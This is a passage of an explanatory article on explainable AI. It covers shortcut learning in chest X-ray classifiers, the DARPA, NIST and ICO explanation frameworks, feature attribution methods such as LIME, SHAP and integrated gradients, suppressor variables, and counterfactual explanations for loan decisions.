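# Explainable AI: what explanation tools and data labels reveal about a model's behaviour and training data

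## What explanations are for, and the kinds there are

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the set of methods for showing people why an AI system gave a particular output. Most of these methods are needed because of machine learning. A programmer who writes a rule by hand can point to it afterwards, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. An explanation method is meant to provide one in a form people can use, such as a coloured map over an image or a short list of the factors behind a refused loan.

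Chest X-rays show what can go wrong without such reasons. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that a neural network could identify which hospital an image came from almost without error, and that the token was among its strongest clues. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so a pneumonia classifier that recognises the hospital can score well while making little use of the lungs. The token is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task.

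A routine accuracy test would not reveal this shortcut. The pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on images from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) A heatmap, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced an output, highlighted the token, but only for the separate network that identified the hospital. The hospital records gave clearer evidence, since ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, reached an AUC of 0.861. On images from a third hospital system, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.815.

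Each of these checks can fail when someone relies on it alone. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), heatmaps highlighted the lower lungs, where a doctor would look, but also monitor wiring and written annotations, so it is unclear how much the wiring mattered. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation tools to expose shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers and warned that testing on outside data is not enough to rule shortcuts out. A shortcut common to all hospitals would still work at a new one. For example, Zech and colleagues note that a classifier may learn to detect the chest tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself.

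### The model, the training data and the world

The training data are the examples from which a model learned, in this case X-rays paired with a label for pneumonia. Field data are the inputs the model receives in use, along with any outcomes and records people later attach to them. Metadata record the source, date, device, site, annotator, licence, group or topic of each example. The ranking that scored 0.861 used only metadata.

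These terms separate three kinds of statement that readers of explanations easily confuse. "The token raises the pneumonia score" is a statement about the model, and a developer can test it by covering the token and running the model again. "34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital carry the pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health" is a statement about the training data, and anyone with the records can check it by counting. "Mount Sinai's patients have pneumonia more often" is a statement about the world, and the count only partly supports it. Zech and colleagues attribute the gap both to sicker patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners at the bedside, and to labelling, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports marked a case as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility.

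An explanation of the model cannot by itself settle either of the other two matters. Few people would conclude from a heatmap that metal tokens cause pneumonia, but that kind of mistake is much easier to make when the highlighted feature sounds like a plausible cause, such as a protein or a person's income.

An explanation may be wrong even as a statement about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how convincing it sounds. If the token drove the score, a heatmap that highlighted the lungs would be unfaithful, even though it would reassure a radiologist. A faithful heatmap would look worse but be more useful, because it would show the token's influence.

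The evidence in the X-ray case came from several parts of an explainable AI environment, which consists of a model, its explanation tools, the records someone keeps about its data, and the people who read the explanations.

### Who asks, and for what

People want different things from an explanation. A developer wants to find and repair a fault, and needs fine detail. An auditor or regulator wants to check whether a pattern of decisions is defensible and meets the rules. A radiologist looking at one patient's image has to decide immediately whether to accept the model's output. Someone refused a loan wants reasons, either to contest the decision or to do better next time, and in some places has a legal right to them. Scientists may hope that a model has picked up a regularity nobody had noticed, and use explanations as a source of hypotheses, which they still have to test by other means.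 An explanation that serves one person may not serve another. For example, a heatmap that highlights a metal token in an image helps the developer, who can crop the token out and retrain the model, but is almost no use to the patient.

Explanation is an old concern in AI. Early systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them. A four-year programme launched in May 2017 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to shape the present field. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The explanations were meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue. The programme's designers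 listed the questions such a user would have: why the system did that, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The first two questions concern a single output. A heatmap of one image does not answer the others, which concern the system's behaviour in general.

DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems, and another to study the psychology of explanation. It judged explanations by whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, performed their task better, and trusted the system to the right degree. By 2021 the studies had involved about 12,700 participants. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a briefing by Turek, the programme's manager, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations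 were more useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder users. The briefing gives no effect sizes, so these are lessons from experience more than measurements, but they do show that users can like an explanation without performing better because of it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached the subject as a measurement body. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what it should demand of a system that claims to be explainable:

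- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand what the system supplies.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output. This is close to faithfulness, and it is independent of whether the output was right.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough. A classifier of bird species that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

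Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that meaning and accuracy conflict, since a lay reader may not understand a full account and a short one leaves things out. To apply the principle of knowledge limits to the pneumonia classifier, somebody must know which hospitals, scanners and patients the training data covered, and that information is in the metadata.

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, by The Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is guidance for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about individuals. Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation, one of which covers data. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, which is what "explanation" means in most technical work. A responsibility explanation names who built and runs the system and whom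 to ask for a human review. The other three describe the steps the organisation took on fairness, on safety and performance, and on impact.

The remaining type, the data explanation, states which data about the person the system used for a particular decision and where they came from. For the system as a whole, it covers the sources of the training and test data, the collection methods, who chose and vetted the data, and how the organisation assessed their quality and labelled them. The ICO also advises developers to add contextual information to their metadata so that people who later receive the processed data can still look for bias. A data explanation for the pneumonia classifier would have had to disclose that the data came from two hospital systems with very different disease rates and different labelling methods, and a careful reader could have suspected the shortcut from this before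 anyone drew a heatmap.

The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* presents the guidance as good practice, not as a statutory code, and the ICO has marked it as under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that since 12 May 2026 the ICO has had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which is unlikely to take effect before 2027. It is unclear whether the code will keep the six types.

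### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An organisation that wants explanations can choose a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree or a regression with a handful of coefficients. In a decision tree, a reader follows the branches from the input to the output, and that path is the explanation. The organisation can instead use a post-hoc explanation, computed for a model that its makers trained without requiring it to be explainable. Phillips and colleagues note that post-hoc tools often need no access to the model's internals, provided that they can feed it chosen inputs and observe the outputs. But a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may disagree with it, whereas the path through a decision tree is faithful because it is how the model reached its output.

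Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. DARPA's programme assumed that they are, and Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph, which they call notional, that puts deep learning at the accurate and opaque end and decision trees at the other. Phillips and colleagues cite the opposing view of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that the trade-off is general and would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless someone can prove that no interpretable model does as well. The choice hardly arises for language models at present. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but note in *Position* that no one knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. Even a readable model leaves some questions unanswered. For example, a decision tree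 that branches on the name of the hospital reveals its shortcut but does not explain why the hospital predicts pneumonia.

The main kinds of explanation differ in the question they answer.

| Kind | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Interpretable model | By what rule does the model turn inputs into outputs? |
| Feature attribution | How much did each part of this input contribute to the output? |
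| Counterfactual explanation | What small change to the input would have changed the output? |
| Concept-based explanation | Which human-recognisable properties, such as "striped", does the model represent and use? |
| The model's own account | What reasons does a language model write down for its answer? |
| Training data attribution | Which training examples had the most effect on this output? |
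| Data explanation | Which data went into the model and into this decision, and where did they come from? |

Some of these explanations are local and concern one or a few outputs, while others are global and describe the whole model. Only training data attribution and the data explanation refer to the examples the model learned from.

### What researchers build and what practitioners use

Researchers have studied some of these kinds of explanation much more than others. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about the claims in each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a study with human users, although 56% claimed to test faithfulness.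 Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31%, followed by feature attribution at 18%. Training data attribution was the least common, at 2%.

These figures are less precise than they look. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, each for one paper and one question, and judged three of them (12%) wrong. A similar error rate overall would matter little for the 77% figure but could matter a good deal for the 2% figure. Their appendix also shows that about half of the papers claim to deal mainly with models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter with post-hoc explanation, which is what Moshkovitz and colleagues are writing about. The broad pattern of many methods and few definitions is strong enough to hold despite both problems, and it also appeared in a smaller sample from a computer vision conference and a language processing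 conference.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, producing methods before settling what they were for. Deep learning also prospered while its theory trailed behind practice, but they argue that it had a clear signal of progress, because predictions became measurably more accurate, and that explainability has no equivalent. This seems right for much of the field, though not all of it. As they say, a counterfactual explanation has a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change to the input that alters the output, and a researcher can check whether a method achieves it.

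The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common type, used by 70.6% of respondents across 16 techniques. Ease of implementation guided the choice of method for 52.9%, and rigorous research backing for 29.4%. To check the results, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge and 35.3% used a quantitative metric, while 23.5% either had not evaluated correctness or had assumed it because the explanation matched their expectations. Matching expectations is a poor test of correctness, since an unfaithful heatmap over the lungs would pass. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was reported as a difficulty by 44.1%, and the same share said that explanations had helped them significantly.

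The sample is small and self-selected. Each of the 34 respondents accounts for almost three percentage points, and seven in ten worked in academia. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. The percentages are therefore no guide to industry at large, but sampling alone does not easily explain the mismatch between the respondents' aims and their tools. Understanding patterns in datasets and increasing trust were the joint most common goals, at 58.8% each, ahead of debugging, yet only three respondents had used training data attribution. Most of the others were trying to learn about their data by examining a model, so what they learned was limited by how accurately the model represented those data and how faithfully the tool explained the model.

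## Feature attribution: scoring the parts of an input

A feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a word in a text, a pixel in an image or a column in a table, a score for its contribution to one output. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so w₁x₁ is a natural score for the first feature. In a neural network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others, so the contributions can't be read directly from the weights. They depend on how "contribution" is defined, and the common methods use different definitions.

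Feature attribution methods share a difficulty, which is that their scores depend on what replaces a removed feature. The obvious way to measure a feature's contribution is to compare the model's output with and without it, but most models cannot run on an input with a gap, so something has to fill the gap.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a complicated model near one input with a simple model that people can read. It needs no access to the model's internals. For a text classifier f, it works as follows:

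1. List the distinct words of the text x.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted. A copy z has a matching code z′, with a 1 for every word that stays and a 0 for every word that goes.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
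5. Fit a linear model g, limited to a small number of words, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible. Its coefficients are the scores.

For an image, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys a patch out instead of deleting it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. In one explanation, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A count of the training data explained why the model had learned to rely on "Posting". The word occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

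The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No patch is responsible for the tone, so no set of patch scores can explain the label. The straight-line fit may also be poor if the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, but a user can check this by measuring the fit's error.

### Shapley values and SHAP

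In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Feature attribution borrows the rule, with features as the members and the model's output as the proceeds. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much v changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With d features, the value for feature i is

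φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two features the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)].

The values always add up to v(all) − v(none), the difference between v when the whole input is known and v when none of it is.

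Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. This result did much to make the method popular, but the scores are unique only for a given value function v, and there are several reasonable ways to choose v.

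Lundberg and Lee's own choice, which they called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), is the average output among inputs that share the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This average is hard to estimate, because few or no examples may match a given input on several features at once. They therefore suggested treating the features as independent, which means filling in the absent features with values from the data at large, without regard to the features that are present. For a linear model the result is simple:

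φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]).

A feature's score is then its weight times its distance from the average. For other models, an exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, because d features form 2ᵈ sets. Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does. It weights the sets so that the fit would give the exact Shapley values if it covered every set. Sets with almost none or almost all of the features get the largest weights.

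### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural networks already compute gradients during training, so this kind of score takes little computation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a single backward pass through an image classifier to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map.

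But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the network's only feature would get no credit, even though the output depends entirely on it.

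Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input x′, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input, averaging the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the one-feature network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline of 0 to x = 2, and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%.

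They also used the method to find problems in two networks. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, they saw that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, and traced this to a fault in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds. Both findings are about the networks, and a developer could confirm them by other means.

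### What stands in for an absent feature

| Method | What stands in for an absent feature |
|---|---|
| LIME | A deleted word or a greyed-out patch |
| SHAP with independent features | Values from the data at large, whatever the other features are |
| Conditional Shapley values | Values from inputs that match on the features still present |
| Gradient | Nothing, since the feature only changes by a tiny amount |
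| Integrated gradients | The baseline's value, such as a black pixel, approached in small steps |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a small example to show how much the choice of baseline matters. The model is f = x₁ × x₂, and the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), they give 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct because they measure different comparisons, just as a patient's risk can be high compared with the average person but ordinary compared with other patients on the ward. However, a heatmap is seldom labelled with its baseline.

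Some baselines also hide features that the model relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects. But xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then zero for any black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however the model uses it. On a chest X-ray, air looks dark and metal looks white. The pocket of air beside a collapsed lung would score close to zero, while the metal token in the corner could score highly, even if the classifier relied on both.

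A more serious problem arises when the filled-in input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose two columns of a table, x₁ and x₂, record the same temperature from two sensors that always agree, and two models use them, f = x₁ and h = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). On every real input x₁ − x₂ is zero, so the models give identical outputs and no accuracy test on such data could tell them apart. Computing Shapley values for the input (1, 1), with 0 for an absent feature, requires running the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the sensors disagree. The scores are 1 and 0 for f, but 11 and −10 for h, because h(1, 0) = 11 and h(0, 1) = −10. Both sets of scores correctly describe their functions, but the 11 and the −10 come entirely from inputs that appear in neither the training data nor the field data, and training did not constrain the model's outputs on those inputs.

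This problem arises in real models whenever features are strongly related. A photograph with a grey patch in the middle, a sentence with half its words missing and a record that combines one patient's age with another's number of grandchildren may all be unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about Shapley values, which are calculated by mixing features of the input with features of the baseline. It also applies to their own method, because the path from a black image to the input consists of dimmed copies that may be unlike the training data too.

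The usual way to score a token (a word or fragment of a word) in a language model's input is to subtract the model's raw score for its answer without the token from its raw score with the token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that common replacements for the removed token, such as a vector of zeros or a random token, take the model outside its training data. The difference in scores then partly measures how the model extrapolates. Gradients avoid the replacement but measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. The paper's solution is to train the model on text with gaps, so that inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, so they have an interest in the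 failings of post-hoc methods, but neither their argument nor their solution depends on that interest.

### A useful feature with no information about the answer

Even with a sensible baseline, an attribution can mislead people about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model will use a patient's age to compare their reading with what is usual at that age. Age is then a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

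Their mathematical version of the problem can be worked through by hand. Let Z be +1 for the half of patients who have the disease and −1 for the half who don't. The two features are X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂, where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise terms with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. X₁ can represent the blood pressure reading and X₂ age, both measured from their averages. Since Z does not appear in X₂, the ill and the healthy have the same distribution of ages.

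The best linear score is X₁ − 0.8·X₂, and a positive score predicts disease. Subtracting 0.8·X₂ removes the part of the noise in the reading that age can predict, which reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.36. A classifier that uses both features is right about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for one that uses only X₁ and 50%, the same as chance, for one that uses only X₂.

A patient with the values (1, −1) has a reading one unit above average and an age one unit below. The score is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, higher than it would be for someone of average age, because a raised reading is more suspicious in a younger person. Both features have an average of zero, so SHAP with independent features gives 1 × 1 = 1.0 to the reading and −0.8 × −1 = 0.8 to age. Age receives 44% of the credit, although it carries no information about who is ill.

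Other methods also credit the suppressor. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) produce the same 1.0 and 0.8, and the gradient is 1 and −0.8 for every patient. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the general case and finds that LIME approximately recovers the model's weights, so it credits the suppressor too. Keeping only the highest-ranked features would not help, because at other noise levels the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

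A doctor who saw these scores might wrongly conclude that the disease affects young people. Another doctor, who knew that it does not, might wrongly reject the model as faulty, even though it is right 95% of the time.

### The same weights under different data

The SHAP values are computed correctly and the model is simple, but the values don't show why X₂ has a weight of −0.8. In a second dataset, the noise in the two features is independent and X₂ carries a signal of its own, X₂ = −0.8·Z + H₂, so ill patients tend to be younger. The best weights are still 1 and −0.8, so the model is still X₁ − 0.8·X₂. Both averages are still zero, so the patient at (1, −1) has the same score of 1.8 and the same SHAP values of 1.0 and 0.8. But X₂ alone now gives an accuracy of about 79%. The weight of −0.8 removes noise in the first dataset and adds evidence in the second. Nothing in the model or its SHAP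 values distinguishes the two cases, so finding out what the 0.8 means requires looking at the training data.

This is why Haufe and colleagues argue that simple models have the same problem. The classifier in the example has only two weights, so a reader can see exactly how it turns inputs into outputs. In that respect, it is as faithful an explanation of itself as a path through a decision tree. But statements about the data, such as "younger patients are at greater risk", do not follow from its weights. People who read a regression coefficient as the strength of a feature's link with the outcome tacitly assume that the features are unrelated to one another. A model with few features still helps, because there are fewer to investigate.

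The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. Suppose an employer's aptitude test understates the ability of one group of applicants by five points, because some questions depend on vocabulary the job does not require. A model that predicts job performance may learn to add the five points back. An attribution will then show that group membership matters, and an auditor may suspect bias, even though the model is using group membership to make its output independent of the group. A model without access to group membership would rank those applicants too low, but its attribution for group membership would be zero, which might reassure the auditor. If the test were equally accurate for everyone, adding the same five points would favour that group.

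Changing the group on one applicant's form does not settle the matter either. The output moves by five points in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs records of how applicants with equal test scores from different groups later performed in the job. (Whether the law allows the employer to use the attribute at all is a separate question.)

### Are the scores wrong?

A good defence of the standard methods is that they describe the function correctly. If a clerk changed the patient's age from −1 to 0 and left the reading unchanged, the model's score would fall by exactly 0.8. If a developer deleted age from the model, accuracy would drop from 95% to 84%, so age would also count as important under common tests of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend the independent version of SHAP on similar grounds, arguing that the alternative confuses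 association with causation.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they object to how people use the results. Someone who looks for new risk factors, judges a model against medical knowledge or decides what to change in a patient's life is reasoning about the target as well as the model. For these purposes, they require a method to give non-zero scores only to features that are, on their own, statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property, and SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all lack it.

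Both sides seem right, because they are asking different questions. A developer who wants to know which columns the model needs should trust the 0.8, but a medical researcher should not.

The association property, however, rules out features that matter only in combination. Suppose that two genes each take the value +1 or −1 at random and that a disease occurs exactly when their product is +1. The two genes together determine the disease completely, but neither is associated with it on its own, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues mention that people hope to use explanations to discover unknown interactions between genes, so a requirement that applies to one feature at a time cannot be right for every purpose they list. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interacting features.

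It is also unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. The two-feature example proves only that the error can happen and can be large. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are common in real data, and give lighting and weather in photographs as likely cases. In the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP, LIME and several other methods failed to reject suppressors as unimportant, but the paper says the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

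### Attributions that use the training data

One response is to return to Lundberg and Lee's original definition and use conditional Shapley values, which fill in absent features with values that fit the ones still present. For the patient at (1, −1), knowing only the age gives an expected score of 0, because a younger patient's lower expected reading exactly cancels the allowance for age. Knowing only the reading gives about 0.85, and knowing both gives 1.8. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.32 for the reading and 0.48 for age. Age, the suppressor, still has a 26% share, down from 44%.

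Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, attribute such errors partly to collider bias. The reading depends on both the disease and age, so among patients with the same reading, the younger ones are more likely to be ill, even though age and the disease are unrelated in the population. Conditional Shapley values reflect this link once the reading is known. Martin and Haufe propose a version that accounts for which variables cause which. The user must supply that causal knowledge, which the data alone do not provide, and a mistake in it would carry over into the scores.

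Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, which the independent version avoids. Suppose that a model uses only x₁, and that a second feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For the input (1, 1), the conditional values are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, so x₂ gets 40% of the credit. Aas, Jullum and Løland, whom Sarpong and Commey cite for the opposite view to Janzing's, accept this kind of result to avoid running the model on impossible inputs like the disagreeing sensors. The conditional version also requires the user to estimate how the features depend on one another, which becomes difficult when there are many features.

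The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, changes the question. It replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X)), which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the data. In the blood pressure example, the covariance is 1.36 for the reading and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for age. Applied to both datasets, the three methods give the following results for the same model, with the Shapley values again for the patient at (1, −1):

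| Method | Age only cancels noise (X₁, X₂) | Age carries a signal (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with independent features | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.8 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.32, 0.48 | 0.91, 0.89 |
| Pattern | 1.36, 0 | 2.64, −2.11 |

Pattern clearly separates the two cases, but its values describe the whole dataset and do not divide up one patient's score. It may give a high value to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses, and it gives zero to both genes in the product example. Pattern is useful for finding which features vary with the model's output, but it would be a poor way for a developer to decide which columns to delete.

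Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to single predictions of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, takes the local linear model that LIME or Kernel SHAP fits and converts its weights in a similar way. On XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images whose informative pixels are known in advance, it gave fewer false positives than the other methods they tried. Haufe helped design both the method and the benchmark, and the benchmark is meant to measure this kind of error, so tests by other groups on more realistic data would be useful.

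All these corrections depend on access to data. Wilming and colleagues observe that the methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero in their analysis all used the statistics of the training data, including the correlations between features. An outside auditor who can only send inputs to a model can still compute LIME scores, or integrated gradients if the model's owner also supplies gradients. But the auditor cannot compute a Pattern for the training data, and cannot tell whether a weight of −0.8 on age removes noise or adds evidence.

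## Counterfactual explanations and the reasons owed to people

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output, such as "with an income of €50,000, you would have received the loan", whereas a feature attribution divides up the output a person received among the input's features. People can understand a counterfactual explanation without technical training or knowledge of the model's internals.

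Suppose that a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 1,

where income is in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments scores 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, so the lender refuses. With an income of €50,000, the score would have been exactly 0. With no missed payments, it would have been 0.2. Each change would have led to approval, so the lender could truthfully give either one as the explanation. A mixture would also have worked, since one missed payment and an income of €37,500 give a score of 0.

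Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for such changes into an optimisation problem. For a model f, an input x and a desired output y′, the counterfactual x′ is the solution to

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises inputs far from the original. In practice, a computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. This resembles training, except that it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

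The distance d needs a common scale for euros and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median distance between its values and their own median in some reference dataset. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate.

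### Choosing among true answers

The reference dataset can decide which counterfactual is closest. Let the MAD of missed payments be 1. If incomes in the reference data vary widely, with a MAD of €20,000, the raise to €50,000 has a distance of 20/20 = 1 and the clean payment record has a distance of 2, so the search returns the raise. If the lender uses a group with more similar incomes, with a MAD of €5,000, the raise has a distance of 4 and the search returns the clean record. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases. (If more than half of the borrowers in the data have never missed a payment, that feature's MAD is zero, and the developer must choose another scale to avoid dividing by zero.)

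Later methods add constraints to the search:

- Actionability: the change involves only features the person can alter. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that being three years younger would have secured an interview.
- Plausibility: the changed input resembles real data. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same kind of search, applied to images, produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes that people can barely see but that make a classifier give a different answer. The altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones.
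- Diversity: the person receives several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues obtain them by starting the search from different random points.

These constraints also favour some answers over others. A strict rule on actionability would remove the clean payment record, because nobody can undo a missed payment, and leave only the raise. But if the lender's records are wrong and the applicant never missed a payment, the counterfactual about the payment record is the useful one. A lender that doesn't want its records questioned has a reason to mention only income. Huang and Grote, citing work by Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call this kind of selection "explanation hacking".

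The weights of 0.5 and 0.04 imply that one missed payment counts for as much as €12,500 of income, but neither counterfactual explains why. Borrowers who missed payments may have defaulted far more often, or the training data may come from a recession, when missed payments had different causes. Missed payments may also partly be a suppressor variable. The counterfactuals would be the same in every case because the search uses the trained weights, not the training examples.

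### Why good advice can fail

Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision next time by changing something. Wachter and colleagues define counterfactuals by holding every other variable constant, and their method uses no knowledge of what causes what, so their counterfactuals may not work as instructions for recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They propose searching for the smallest intervention, which is the set of actions that takes the least effort and leads to approval once its knock-on effects are included.

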